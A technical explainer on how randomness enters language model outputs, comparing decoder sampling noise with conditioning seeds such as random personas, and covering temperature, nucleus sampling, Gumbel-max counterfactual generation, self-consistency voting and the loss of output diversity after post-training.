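# Where a language model's randomness should come from: sampling noise or conditioned seeds

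## How randomness enters a language model's answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes how probable each possible next piece is, given the text so far, and a much simpler program, the decoder, picks one. If you ask such a system the same question twice, the answers will often differ. The difference can arise in two places. The decoder may pick at random, and this randomness is called *sampling noise*. Or the decoder may follow a fixed rule, and the answers differ because the surrounding software adds something random to the input. This random item is called a *conditioning seed*, and it can be a meaningless string, a description of a person to imitate, or a plan chosen at random from several.

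The choice between sampling noise and conditioned seeds hardly matters to someone who wants one surprising sentence, but it matters to people who want the same answer again next month, need to know whether a refusal was the model's consistent response or due to chance, or must reconstruct what a software agent did over hundreds of steps.

### Tokens, scores and probabilities

Models work in tokens, each a word or part of one. The *Glossary* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts a Claude token at roughly 3.5 English characters. A model has a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and at each step it gives every token a raw score, called a logit.

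Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, set out the arithmetic. The model condenses the text so far into a long list of numbers, $h$. Each token $i$ in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, $w_i$, and a constant, $b_i$, both learned in training. The score is

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i,$$

which is large when the two lists line up. Because $h$ depends on the whole preceding text, a change anywhere in the input can move every score at once. Conditioning seeds work by this route.

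Scores can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature. Dividing by a small $T$ widens the gaps between scores and concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, while dividing by a large $T$ narrows the gaps and spreads the probability more evenly.

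Suppose a model is given the request "Suggest a name for a character." For simplicity, its vocabulary holds only four names, each a single token, and it gives Clara a score of 2.5, Thomas 1.35, Ingrid 1.0 and Osric −1.0. (The names are invented; the scores come from a worked example by Hydari and Iqbal.) At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to 19.13. Clara's probability is therefore 12.18/19.13, or 0.637. The other probabilities are calculated the same way.

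| Temperature | Clara | Thomas | Ingrid | Osric | Token entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 1.78 |

The last column gives the token entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0 when one name has all the probability and 2 when the four names are equally likely.

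Temperature changes the odds between the names but never their order. For any two tokens, the odds are $e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$. Clara beats Osric by 33 to 1 at temperature 1, by about 1,100 to 1 at temperature 0.5, and by fewer than 6 to 1 at temperature 2. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that temperature alters only how aggressively the decoder explores what the model knows, not the knowledge itself. If the model has given a good name a very low score, raising the temperature makes that name more likely only by also making every other low-scoring name more likely.

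Under controlled conditions, the steps so far give the same scores for the same input. Some training methods inject randomness into the network, but standard practice is to turn it off when the model answers. Any randomness in the answer then comes from the decoder.

### How the decoder picks

The simplest decoding method, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, so it returns Clara every time on the toy request. In the terms of *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026), this is sampling from a distribution with all its weight on one token. People also call it temperature zero. The name is slightly loose because the softmax formula divides by the temperature, so software that accepts a temperature of 0 usually treats it as a special case and takes the token with the top score. Greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text.

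A sampling decoder draws from the probabilities instead. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the tokens to pieces of a stick one unit long, and the random number to the point where a dart hits the stick. At temperature 1, Clara occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.637, Thomas from 0.637 to 0.839, Ingrid from 0.839 to 0.981, and Osric the rest. A dart at 0.75 hits Thomas. Changing the temperature changes the lengths of the pieces, so the same dart hits Clara at temperature 0.5 and Ingrid at temperature 2. The answer therefore depends on both the random number and the probabilities.

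A real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of improbable tokens, most of them nonsense in context, and their combined probability can be high enough that one is sampled fairly often. Decoders therefore usually remove some tokens before sampling. Top-k truncation keeps the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. With $k = 2$ at temperature 1, Clara rises to 0.76, Thomas to 0.24, and the other names become impossible. Top-p truncation, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p = 0.9$ at temperature 1, that set is Clara, Thomas and Ingrid, because the first two reach only 0.839. At temperature 0.5, the first two are enough.

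This flexibility is the reason for top-p. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, explains that a fixed $k$ includes gibberish when the model has only one or two sensible continuations and excludes good candidates when it has hundreds.

The decoder appends each chosen token to the text, and the model then computes the next one from the longer text. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible twenty-token continuations. A different token near the beginning changes the input to every later step, so two sampled answers can start with the same four words and end up completely different.

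The random numbers used to sample each token come from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic algorithm that takes a starting number, the *sampler seed*, and computes a long sequence of numbers that behave like random draws for practical purposes. Restarting the generator from the same seed produces the same numbers in the same order. If the probabilities at the first step are also the same, the first token is the same, so the input to the second step is the same, and so on to the end of the answer. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script that demonstrates this by loading the small model GPT-2 twice, giving each copy a generator with the same seed, and checking that the two copies sample identical text.

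Sampling is therefore random, but reusing the seed can repeat it. Most users see only the randomness because services pick a new seed unless told otherwise, as Google's *Content generation parameters* describes. On commercial servers, outputs can differ between runs even without random sampling, because the arithmetic may come out slightly differently (numerical nondeterminism). Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs at temperature 0.

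### Two things called a seed

The word "seed" has by now two meanings, and confusing them makes most discussions of this subject hard to follow.

A sampler seed starts the decoder's random number generator and never becomes part of the model's input. In an example from the documentation of Cohere, a company that sells access to its own language models, the user's message is "say a random word", and the program sends the number 45 in a separate field called seed. The model computes its scores from the message alone, so changing the seed to 46 would change the random draw but not the scores for the first token. If the user had typed "seed 45" into the message, those characters would have become tokens, and every score could have changed.

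That typed-in version is a crude conditioning seed. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) gave the name *seed-conditioning* to putting a random item in the model's input text. The item doesn't have to be a number or mean anything.

Both can be tried on the character request. In one set of runs, the input is always "Suggest a name for a character," the temperature is 1, and the sampler seed changes each time. Over a thousand runs, Clara comes up about 637 times, Thomas 202, Ingrid 142 and Osric 19.

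In another set of runs, the decoder is greedy and picks tokens without random sampling. The surrounding software uses a random number generator outside the model to pick a persona from a list, and places it before the request. One run begins "You are the captain of a Norwegian trawler," and suppose this makes Ingrid's score the highest. Greedy decoding then returns Ingrid whenever that persona comes up. Another begins "You are a scribe in ninth-century Wessex," and the answer is Osric. A third begins "You are a dentist in Leeds," which changes the scores a little but leaves Clara's the highest. If the software picks evenly among the three personas, each of these names appears a third of the time and Thomas never appears.

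In symbols, with $x$ for the request, the sampled runs compute

$$y = \text{Sample}\big(p(\cdot \mid x),\, r\big)$$

where $r$, the stream of random numbers, is the only thing that changes. The persona runs compute

$$y = \text{Greedy}\big(p(\cdot \mid s, x)\big)$$

where $s$, the persona, changes and the rest is fixed.

Osric had a one-in-fifty chance under sampling but became certain under the right persona. However, three personas can give at most three answers, and they gave three here only because each happened to make a different name the most likely. Had all three been dentists, the software would have chosen among them at random and got Clara every time. Sampling at temperature 1 needs no list of personas, but its variety depends on the model's own probabilities, which strongly favour Clara.

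### Who controls the dice

Until recently, developers could set both kinds of randomness on almost any commercial model, but this is no longer true. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and top-p settings whenever the model reasons before answering, and reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values produce an error. According to the programming site Real Python, Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page says the service accepts custom values but ignores them. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference also marks the sampler seed as deprecated, and it promised only a "best effort" at repeatable output.

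On these models, the vendor controls the sampling, so developers can change only the input. A developer can add a random persona to a request to Claude Fable 5.2 but cannot request greedy decoding, so any variety from the persona is mixed with sampling noise. To run the clean comparison in the last example, an experimenter needs a model on their own machines or a service, such as Cohere's, that still accepts a temperature and a seed.

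### Why people want variety, and why it worries them

A greedy decoder that receives the same prompt ten times returns the same answer each time, so a writer who wants ten plot ideas gets only one. Synthetic data, the text that models write to train other models, also needs variety, because ten thousand near-copies of one exam question are little more useful than a single copy. Variety also helps when a model makes repeated attempts at a hard problem. If a model solves a problem three times in ten, five independent attempts include at least one success with probability $1 - 0.7^5$, about 83 percent, whereas five greedy attempts all give the same answer. Predictability is also a weakness in games, where a player who always opens rock-paper-scissors with rock will lose to an opponent who notices.

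The four toy scores come from Hydari and Iqbal, where they belong to a customer-support agent (a model that takes actions through software tools) handling a refund. The agent can look up the order, escalate the case, ask a clarifying question, or deny the request. Denial has the small probability that Osric had in the writer's example. At temperature 1 the agent denies 19 customers in a thousand, and at temperature 2 it denies 79, though all of them wrote the same words. A tester who tries the agent once at temperature 1 has a 98 percent chance of not seeing a denial, and after fifty tries the chance is still 38 percent. Researchers who use models to label data have a milder form of the same problem, since a label that changes from run to run is a poor measurement. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) proposes a protocol for dealing with it.

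Greedy decoding would remove this source of randomness, so the agent would look up every customer's order. But where the top-scoring action is a mistake, the agent would make that mistake for every customer, and its behaviour can still change with the databases and tools around it. If the randomness comes from a conditioning seed, such as a persona, a tester can list the personas and try each one. But a persona that the developer added for variety may change the answer in ways nobody asked for, and a list of random strings may be far too long to test.

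The question is which source of randomness suits each purpose, such as brainstorming for a novelist or handling refunds.

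## Why the two methods are mathematically close, and where they differ

A sampling decoder is random only because its random numbers are. Fix those numbers, and the whole answer becomes a function of two things,

$$y = f(x, u),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $u = (u_1, u_2, \dots)$ is the list of random numbers, one entry per token. Each token follows from the text so far and its own random number, which is why reusing a sampler seed repeats an answer. Temperature, top-k and top-p do not disturb the argument, because they are fixed operations on the scores before the draw.

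The persona runs have the same form, with the persona in place of $u$. The two methods differ in how the random item enters the calculation. Samplers also differ from one another in this way, even when each token has the same probability under all of them.

### Two ways to draw the same token

*Inverse-CDF sampling* is the dart-and-stick method from the previous section. The CDF, or cumulative distribution function, is the running total of the probabilities. The decoder puts the tokens in a fixed order, computes the running totals $F_j = p_1 + \dots + p_j$, draws a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and picks the first token whose total exceeds $u$. Token $j$ is picked when $F_{j-1} \le u < F_j$, and since that interval has length $p_j$, this happens with probability $p_j$.

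Suppose three tokens, A, B and C, have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The running totals are 0.6, 0.9 and 1. If $u = 0.72$, the decoder picks B, because $u$ falls between 0.6 and 0.9.

The *Gumbel-max trick* uses a separate random number for every token. The decoder turns each $u_i$ into $g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$, which follows a bell-like but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, and picks

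$$y = \arg\max_i \,(\ln p_i + g_i).$$

Since $\ln p_i$ equals the model's score divided by the temperature, minus a constant shared by all tokens, the decoder can add the noise directly to the scaled scores. Sampling is then equivalent to greedy decoding on these noisy scores.

It is not obvious that this gives the right probabilities. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, write the rule in an equivalent form that makes the proof short: the winner is the token with the smallest value of $-\ln(u_i)/p_i$. Treat that value as token $i$'s finishing time in a race. The token is still running at time $t$ if $u_i < e^{-p_i t}$, which has probability $e^{-p_i t}$. To win, it must finish at some time $t$ while all the others are still running, so its chance of winning is

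$$\int_0^\infty p_i e^{-p_i t} \prod_{j \ne i} e^{-p_j t}\, dt = p_i \int_0^\infty e^{-t}\, dt = p_i,$$

because the probabilities in the exponent add up to one.

Suppose the random numbers for A, B and C are 0.30, 0.80 and 0.50. B wins again. Now suppose a small edit to the prompt changes the probabilities to 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, while the random numbers stay the same.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
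| Random number $u_i$ | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Gumbel noise $g_i$ | −0.19 | 1.50 | 0.37 |
| $\ln p_i + g_i$ with probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.70 | **0.30** | −1.94 |
| $\ln p_i + g_i$ with probabilities 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 | −0.47 | **−0.11** | −2.63 |

Gumbel-max stays with B. Inverse-CDF sampling switches to A, whose stretch of the stick now runs to 0.75 and covers 0.72.

Gumbel-max still picks B after the edit because B's noise exceeds A's by 1.69. A can overtake B only when the odds of A against B pass $e^{1.69}$, or about 5.4 to 1, and the edit raised them only from 2 to 1 to 3.75 to 1. With less favourable noise, B would have lost to A. But C could not have replaced B under any noise, because the edit cut C's probability by half and B's by only a third. Oberst and Sontag named this property *counterfactual stability* in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural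 Causal Models* (2019). Suppose a sampler picked token $i$, and a change multiplies $i$'s probability by at least as much as $j$'s. The property requires that the same noise not switch the choice from $i$ to $j$. They proved that Gumbel-max has this property. The noise terms are the same before and after the change, so they cancel when we compare $i$'s lead over $j$ before and after, leaving only the change in the odds.

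Inverse-CDF sampling lacks this property. With $u = 0.88$ and the original probabilities, the decoder picks B. If the probabilities of A, B and C change to 0.40, 0.46 and 0.14, it picks C, even though B's probability grew proportionally more than C's. B's interval got longer, but it also moved left because A, which comes before it, shrank.

Daliri and colleagues also give the exact chance that two sets of probabilities, $p$ and $q$, yield the same token when they share Gumbel noise:

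$$\Pr[\text{same token}] = \sum_j \frac{1}{\sum_i \max(p_i/p_j,\; q_i/q_j)},$$

where the outer sum runs over the tokens possible under both. For the original and edited probabilities this comes to 84.7 percent. No method can exceed 85 percent here, the total of the smaller of the two probabilities for each token. Inverse-CDF sampling with a shared $u$ agrees 80 percent of the time, and two independent draws agree 51.5 percent of the time. The figure for inverse-CDF sampling depends on the order of the tokens, though. Put B first, then A, then C, and it reaches the full 85 percent. In a real vocabulary the order is an accident of how someone built the token list.

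### What a same-seed comparison can tell you

Someone who wants to know whether a name in the prompt affects the answer might run the prompt twice, once with each name, using the same sampler seed. Any difference in the answer is then due to the name, but whether a given seed shows a difference also depends on the sampler. In the A, B, C example, the edit changes the answer under one sampler but not the other, even though both choose B 30 percent of the time before the edit and 20 percent after it. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that two mechanisms can agree on every observable frequency, before and after any change, and still disagree about what would have happened in a particular case. What the model would have said in that case is therefore defined only once the sampler is specified.

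They defend Gumbel-max as the natural choice. If a sampler adds independent noise from a single distribution to each score and picks the option with the largest total, then with three or more options only Gumbel noise reproduces the softmax probabilities. This is a good argument for people who accept that model of choice, but other samplers are also counterfactually stable. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the default sampler in PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, implements Gumbel-max, so many people already use it without knowing.

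Reusing a seed does not keep the random numbers aligned with token positions when generation restarts partway through an answer. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) wanted to change a word in the middle of an answer and have the model rewrite the rest with the original noise. Because the edited text goes in as input, a generator restarted from the same seed would use its first random numbers for what used to be, say, the twentieth token. They therefore stored the generator's internal state at each step and restored the matching state for each position. In PyTorch, this takes sixteen integers per token, while storing the noise itself would take one number for every token in the vocabulary at every step.

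Their demonstration is a short fantasy story by Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open model, about a Captain Lyra who seeks a magical island and loses everyone she loves. They renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and had the model regenerate the rest. With fresh noise, the new story departed from the old one after a few words. With the original noise, it matched word for word until the captain sights the island, then diverged to a happy ending. The name should have been irrelevant, but it shifted the probabilities enough to change the plot. Across 4,000 edited answers to ordinary user questions, reusing the noise kept the new text closer to the old on both models they tried. Inverse-CDF sampling also helped, but less than Gumbel-max.

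The method can reveal effects that a plain comparison misses. Chatzi and colleagues had the same model invent census records, changed each person's sex, and regenerated what followed with the same noise. Most of the men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most of the women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. Yet the median incomes of men and women in the original records were identical. With only 114 invented people, this demonstrates the method but hardly measures the model's bias.

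Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model and kept the prompt the same. They started from finished texts whose noise nobody had recorded, so for each token they sampled noise values that would have led the original model to choose it. They then applied that noise to an edited model. One edit was meant to make GPT2-XL, an older model, place the Louvre in Rome. When the prompts came from random, unrelated Wikipedia articles, the edited model's text differed from the original by 10 to 15 percent, and the other kinds of edit they tried changed it more. On sentences about the Louvre, 45 percent of the rewritten versions still put it in Paris. Many different noise values could have produced the same original text, so each rewritten sentence is one the edited model could have produced, but it may not be the one it would have produced with the noise actually used.

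*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that shared noise also favours the original output. In the worked example, B has a 20 percent chance under the edited probabilities, but if B was the original pick, the shared Gumbel noise produces it again about 66 percent of the time. A tester who starts from one bad answer and asks whether a different prompt would have avoided it will therefore get that answer again more often than new users would. Averaging over many seeds removes this bias, because sharing noise changes only how the outputs pair up, not how often each prompt produces each output.

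The remaining benefit is precision, which Corvelo Benz and colleagues measured by comparing different models on the same noise. If two identical copies of a model are tested with independent draws, one will get some questions right that the other gets wrong, and it takes many runs to establish that they are equally good. With shared noise, their answers never differ. In general, sharing noise reduces the variance of the difference between two scores by twice their covariance. For two Llama models with about one and three billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), sharing noise made the comparison equally accurate with 40 percent fewer samples on a set of computer science questions. The reduction reached 75 percent for closely related models, and there was none for very different ones.

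They also found that sharing noise can change a ranking based on win rate, which is how often each model's answer beats the others'. When a judge model compared answers to open-ended questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a compressed copy of it ranked joint first under independent draws, but the original ranked first alone under shared noise. They suggest that existing rankings may partly reflect luck. Much of the effect seems to arise because sharing noise produces more ties, which a win rate ignores. In the simple two-answer case they analyse, wins minus losses are the same with shared or independent noise.

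### Feeding the random numbers to the model

So far the random numbers have stayed in the decoder, where the model cannot use them. *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (Draxler, Will and colleagues, 2025) moves them into the model's input to speed up generation. An ordinary model cannot compute the next token until the decoder has picked the current one, because that choice depends on a random number the model doesn't receive. But the text so far and $u_1$ together determine the first new token, so a model that receives $u_1$ as input could in principle compute that token itself. Given $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, it could compute three tokens at once. Draxler and colleagues prove that, for any number of tokens, a function exists that computes them from the text and the random numbers.

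To train a network to compute it, they take an existing model as a teacher and a piece of text. For each token in the text, they compute the teacher's probabilities, find the token's stretch of the stick, and choose a random point within that stretch. That point is a random number that would have led the teacher to produce this token. The student network receives the start of the text plus these numbers, each encoded as 32 binary digits, and learns to produce the tokens. In use, the software draws new random numbers, places them in the input, and takes the student's most probable token at every position.

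That last step is greedy decoding on a randomly conditioned input, so the sampling noise has become a conditioning seed. The seed determines which of the teacher's possible answers the student gives. If the student has learned its task perfectly, each answer is as frequent as before, so the seed adds no variety of its own, whereas the trawler captain in the earlier example changed the frequencies. An ordinary model wouldn't use the number this way if a user typed 0.72 into the prompt, because nothing in its training tied that number to a point on the stick.

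In practice, students do make mistakes. In a test on programming problems, fewer than 1 percent of the student's two-token openings were nonsense such as "def sys", which mixes the start of a function definition with the name of a code library, compared with about 60 percent for a model that predicted the two tokens independently. For general text, Draxler and colleagues trained a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna and used the original to check its proposals, keeping each token that the original would have picked with the same random number. Together, the two models generated text 2.4 times as fast as the original alone and produced an average of 4.2 accepted tokens per check. This speedup requires hardware that can process many tokens in parallel.

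When the randomness moves inside the model, the student puts nearly all its probability on one token. Users can then no longer adjust the temperature or see how uncertain the teacher was, for example that it gave B a 30 percent chance. Draxler and colleagues therefore built a second version that receives the random numbers for the earlier tokens but not the one for the token being predicted. The earlier random numbers stand in for the earlier tokens, and the model returns ordinary probabilities for the next token. On sequences of New York taxi pick-ups, this version predicted almost exactly as well as a conventional model.

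### One random plan or a coin at every step

Game theorists had settled a closely related question by 1953. In a mixed strategy, a player chooses a complete plan at random before play begins, with a response to every situation, and then follows it without randomising again. In a behaviour strategy, she randomises afresh at each move. Kuhn's theorem, as stated in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025), is that a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that reaches each point in the game with the same probability. Perfect recall means that the player remembers everything she knew at her earlier moves and everything she chose. Under the same condition, every behaviour strategy also has an equivalent mixed strategy, since she can make all her coin flips in advance and write down the results.

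Suppose the random plan is "A then A" half the time and "B then B" half the time. A player who randomises at each step can copy it by flipping a coin for the first move and then repeating that move. In general, she plays each later move with the probability it has in the random plan, given the moves so far.

A language model writing a single answer meets the condition as long as the whole text fits in its input, because the decoder appends each token to the text and the model reads all of it before the next step. Token-by-token sampling can therefore produce any distribution over complete answers that a randomly chosen plan could. The theorem guarantees that suitable probabilities exist, but we need experiments to find out whether a particular model has learned them.

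Separate calls to a model do not share memory. Suppose a program has two calls write two chapters of a novel at the same time, and each call names the heroine Clara or Ingrid with equal probability. If the calls draw independently, the names match half the time. If the program flips one coin and writes the chosen name into both prompts, the names always match, provided both calls follow the instruction. Using the same sampler seed for both calls would also work if the prompts were identical, but these prompts are for different chapters. The token probabilities will differ, and the name may be the fifth token of one chapter and the ninth of the other, so different random numbers would select it.

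The calls would also agree if they always chose Clara, but then there would be no variety. Against an opponent, being predictable can mean losing. Cristau, David and Horn (2010), in *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?*, describe a game in which a player who cannot observe her own moves must play "aa" or "bb" without letting her opponent guess which. If she randomises each move separately, she wins at most half the time, but if she draws the whole sequence beforehand, she wins with certainty in the long run.

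Shared randomness is harmful when the calls should give different answers. In another of their games, a driver must stay on the road at one junction and leave it at another, but she cannot tell the junctions apart or remember having passed one. Any plan chosen in advance tells her to do the same thing at both, so she never gets home. If she flips a coin at each junction, she gets home one time in four. Likewise, two calls with identical prompts and the same seed will never give different names, whereas independent fair draws between two names will differ half the time. A program can solve this by numbering the calls in their prompts, so that each call's output can depend on its number.

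The two methods can also differ when the number of plans is limited. *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies* (Main and Randour, 2022) shows that for players with finite memory, randomising only at the start is strictly weaker than randomising at each move. A player who flips a coin in every round of an endless game can produce infinitely many sequences, and no finite list of finite plans covers them. The list of three personas had the same weakness, since it allowed at most three answers. Longer random strings allow more answers, with each extra binary digit doubling the number possible.

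### What still separates them

The mathematics lets one method imitate the other, but four practical differences remain.

Both kinds of randomness can be fixed before the first token. A conditioning seed is available from the start. The decoder uses sampling noise one token at a time, but a pseudorandom generator's seed already determines all of its later numbers, and Parallel Token Prediction draws them all in advance. Drawing randomness early helps only if the model can use it early. In ordinary sampling, the model settles on a story's heroine when it samples her name, and everything after that has to fit. A model conditioned on a plan can prepare for the ending from the first sentence.

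This depends on whether the model can read the random item. The model cannot read a sampler seed, so the seed can only select among answers in the proportions the model has already set. The model can read a persona or a plan, so either can change those proportions, as one did for Osric.

The two methods also differ in who controls the randomness. Vendors often don't let users set the sampling noise, but anyone who writes part of the prompt can choose a conditioning seed and keep trying new ones until a convenient answer appears. Users can do the same with a sampler seed if the service accepts one, but they can reach only answers that the unmodified prompt might have produced anyway.

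Finally, a conditioning seed is part of the input, so an ordinary log of prompts preserves it. Sampling noise is lost unless someone records the generator's seed or state, along with the sampling rule. The backward inference method of Ravfogel and colleagues can find noise that fits a finished text, but many sets of random numbers would have produced the same words, and we can't tell from the text alone which set the decoder used.

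## What sampling from the output gives, and where it runs short

Output sampling needs no list of personas and no further training. At temperature 1, with no tokens removed, each answer comes up about as often as the model's probabilities imply, so repeating a request many times estimates those probabilities. If the answer is Clara in 637 of 1,000 runs, the model gives Clara a probability of about 0.64, plus or minus 0.03.

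If the vendor exposes the model's output probabilities, a programmer can read the probability of a one-word answer directly. When a mathematics problem takes a page of working, a great many different pages can lead to the same answer, and the probability of that answer is the sum of the probabilities of all those pages. Nobody can list them all, but sampling estimates the sum, so the spread of the sampled answers is a usable sign of how uncertain the model is.

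### Voting over sampled solutions

*Self-consistency* uses this. The program samples several solutions to one problem, ignores the working, and returns the most frequent final answer. Suppose the correct answer is 15 and the model can begin its solution in three ways. One has probability 0.4 and leads to 12, and the other two have probability 0.3 each and lead to 15. A greedy decoder takes the most probable opening and outputs 12 every time. Sampled solutions reach 15 in 60 percent of runs, so the majority answer is right 68 percent of the time with five samples and 79 percent of the time with fifteen.

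Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the gain from voting over several samples on Olmo 3, a family of open models with published checkpoints from each stage of training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model (trained only to continue text) solved 56 percent in one attempt, and voting over sixteen samples added 24 percent. Olmo 3 Think, a version trained further to reason step by step, solved 93 percent in one attempt, and voting added 0.4 percent. Much of that difference arises because a model at 93 percent has little left to gain. Two versions that both solved about 49 percent of a set of algebra problems give a fairer comparison. The one with twice as much variety among its correct solutions gained 15 percent from voting, and the other gained 7.

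Voting fails when the model's most frequent answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, voting did worse than a single greedy answer for every model Karouzos and colleagues tested. Answer frequencies measure the model's confidence, which can differ from its chance of being right.

Like sampling, greedy decoding from a fixed prompt needs no extra prompt or training. But it produces only one answer, so you can't estimate uncertainty from the spread of answers or take a vote among them.

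Sampling also loses most of the variety in the text the model learned from. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) studied three families of open models with accessible training text. Wu and Farnia took passages from that text, gave each model the first three to five tokens, and compared its next two to four tokens with the real ones. Their score is roughly the number of distinguishable continuations, after subtracting the variety of the beginnings.

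| | Training text | Sampling, no tokens removed | Top-p sampling | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 339 | 297 | 287 | 219 |
| Pythia | 263 | 242 | 232 | 176 |
| GPT-Neo | 260 | 239 | 230 | 179 |

A greedy decoder produces only one continuation per beginning, yet it scores far above 1, because the measure also counts differences between the continuations of similar beginnings. The greedy score is therefore a better baseline than 1. Measured from that baseline, plain sampling recovers 66 to 76 percent of the variety in the training text. Sampling follows the distributions that the models learned, so the rest of the variety seems to be missing from those distributions.

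### How post-training narrows the choice

Most people use models that developers have put through *post-training*, not base models. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then raises the probability of answers that people or other models rated higher, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that pass some test. The resulting model is more helpful, but its token entropy is often much lower than the base model's.

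West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. They asked each for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid replies. The base models came fairly close to an even spread. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7 and were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread. The base models also gave 7 most often, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing preference.

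Asking for ten numbers in one reply made the totals more even, but it did so because the post-trained models avoided repeats. Their lists most often had none, which looks random to people, whereas a fair generator most often repeats itself three times in such a list, as the base models did.

Their games come closest to measuring token entropy directly. Each model played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that read the model's next-token probabilities and countered its most probable move. A player who gives each move a probability of one third breaks even. The base models usually gave their most probable move a probability near one half. In some rounds the post-trained models favoured one move much more heavily, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-Instruct was at times almost certain to make it. That model lost 67 percent of its rounds and won 17 percent, while its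 base model lost 49 percent and won 34 percent. An opponent that can see the probabilities is an extreme test, but an ordinary opponent could notice some of the same patterns by watching the model play.

West and Potts also found evidence of a possible cause. In small poetry contests judged by people, the base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but never the most pleasant. The judges' overall preference correlated weakly with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08), so training on such preferences would reward pleasant poems but not original ones.

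Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss of variety stage by stage. They drew 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. This measures variety of ideas rather than token entropy, and is closer to what a user notices. The table gives the changes as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
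|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The Think version lost most of its variety when it was trained on worked solutions from only two other models. Instruct, which answers without showing its reasoning, learned from a broader mixture and lost more of its variety in preference training. Making the Think models answer directly restored almost no variety, so the written reasoning had not caused the loss.

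Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers and was worth losing. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct programs on one set of programming problems, less than a tenth of the loss remained. On an instruction-following test, 83 percent remained. In story writing, the effective number of different stories among sixteen fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although a judge model preferred the new stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time.

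Sampling adds little variety when a model gives nearly all the probability to one answer. Smith's *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!* describes an informal test in which Claude Opus 4.5 received the same request for a random male name 100 times under default sampling and answered "Marcus" every time. If all other names together had even a 3 percent chance, only about one in twenty such tests would give "Marcus" 100 out of 100 times. However, the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 gave more varied names than their 4.5 predecessors across all the prompts Smith tried.

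### How alike are the answers?

The best-known evidence that models repeat themselves on ordinary requests comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, using temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, and report 25 models in detail. They compared answers by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing meaning, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical texts. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82, so asking several models adds less variety than one might hope.

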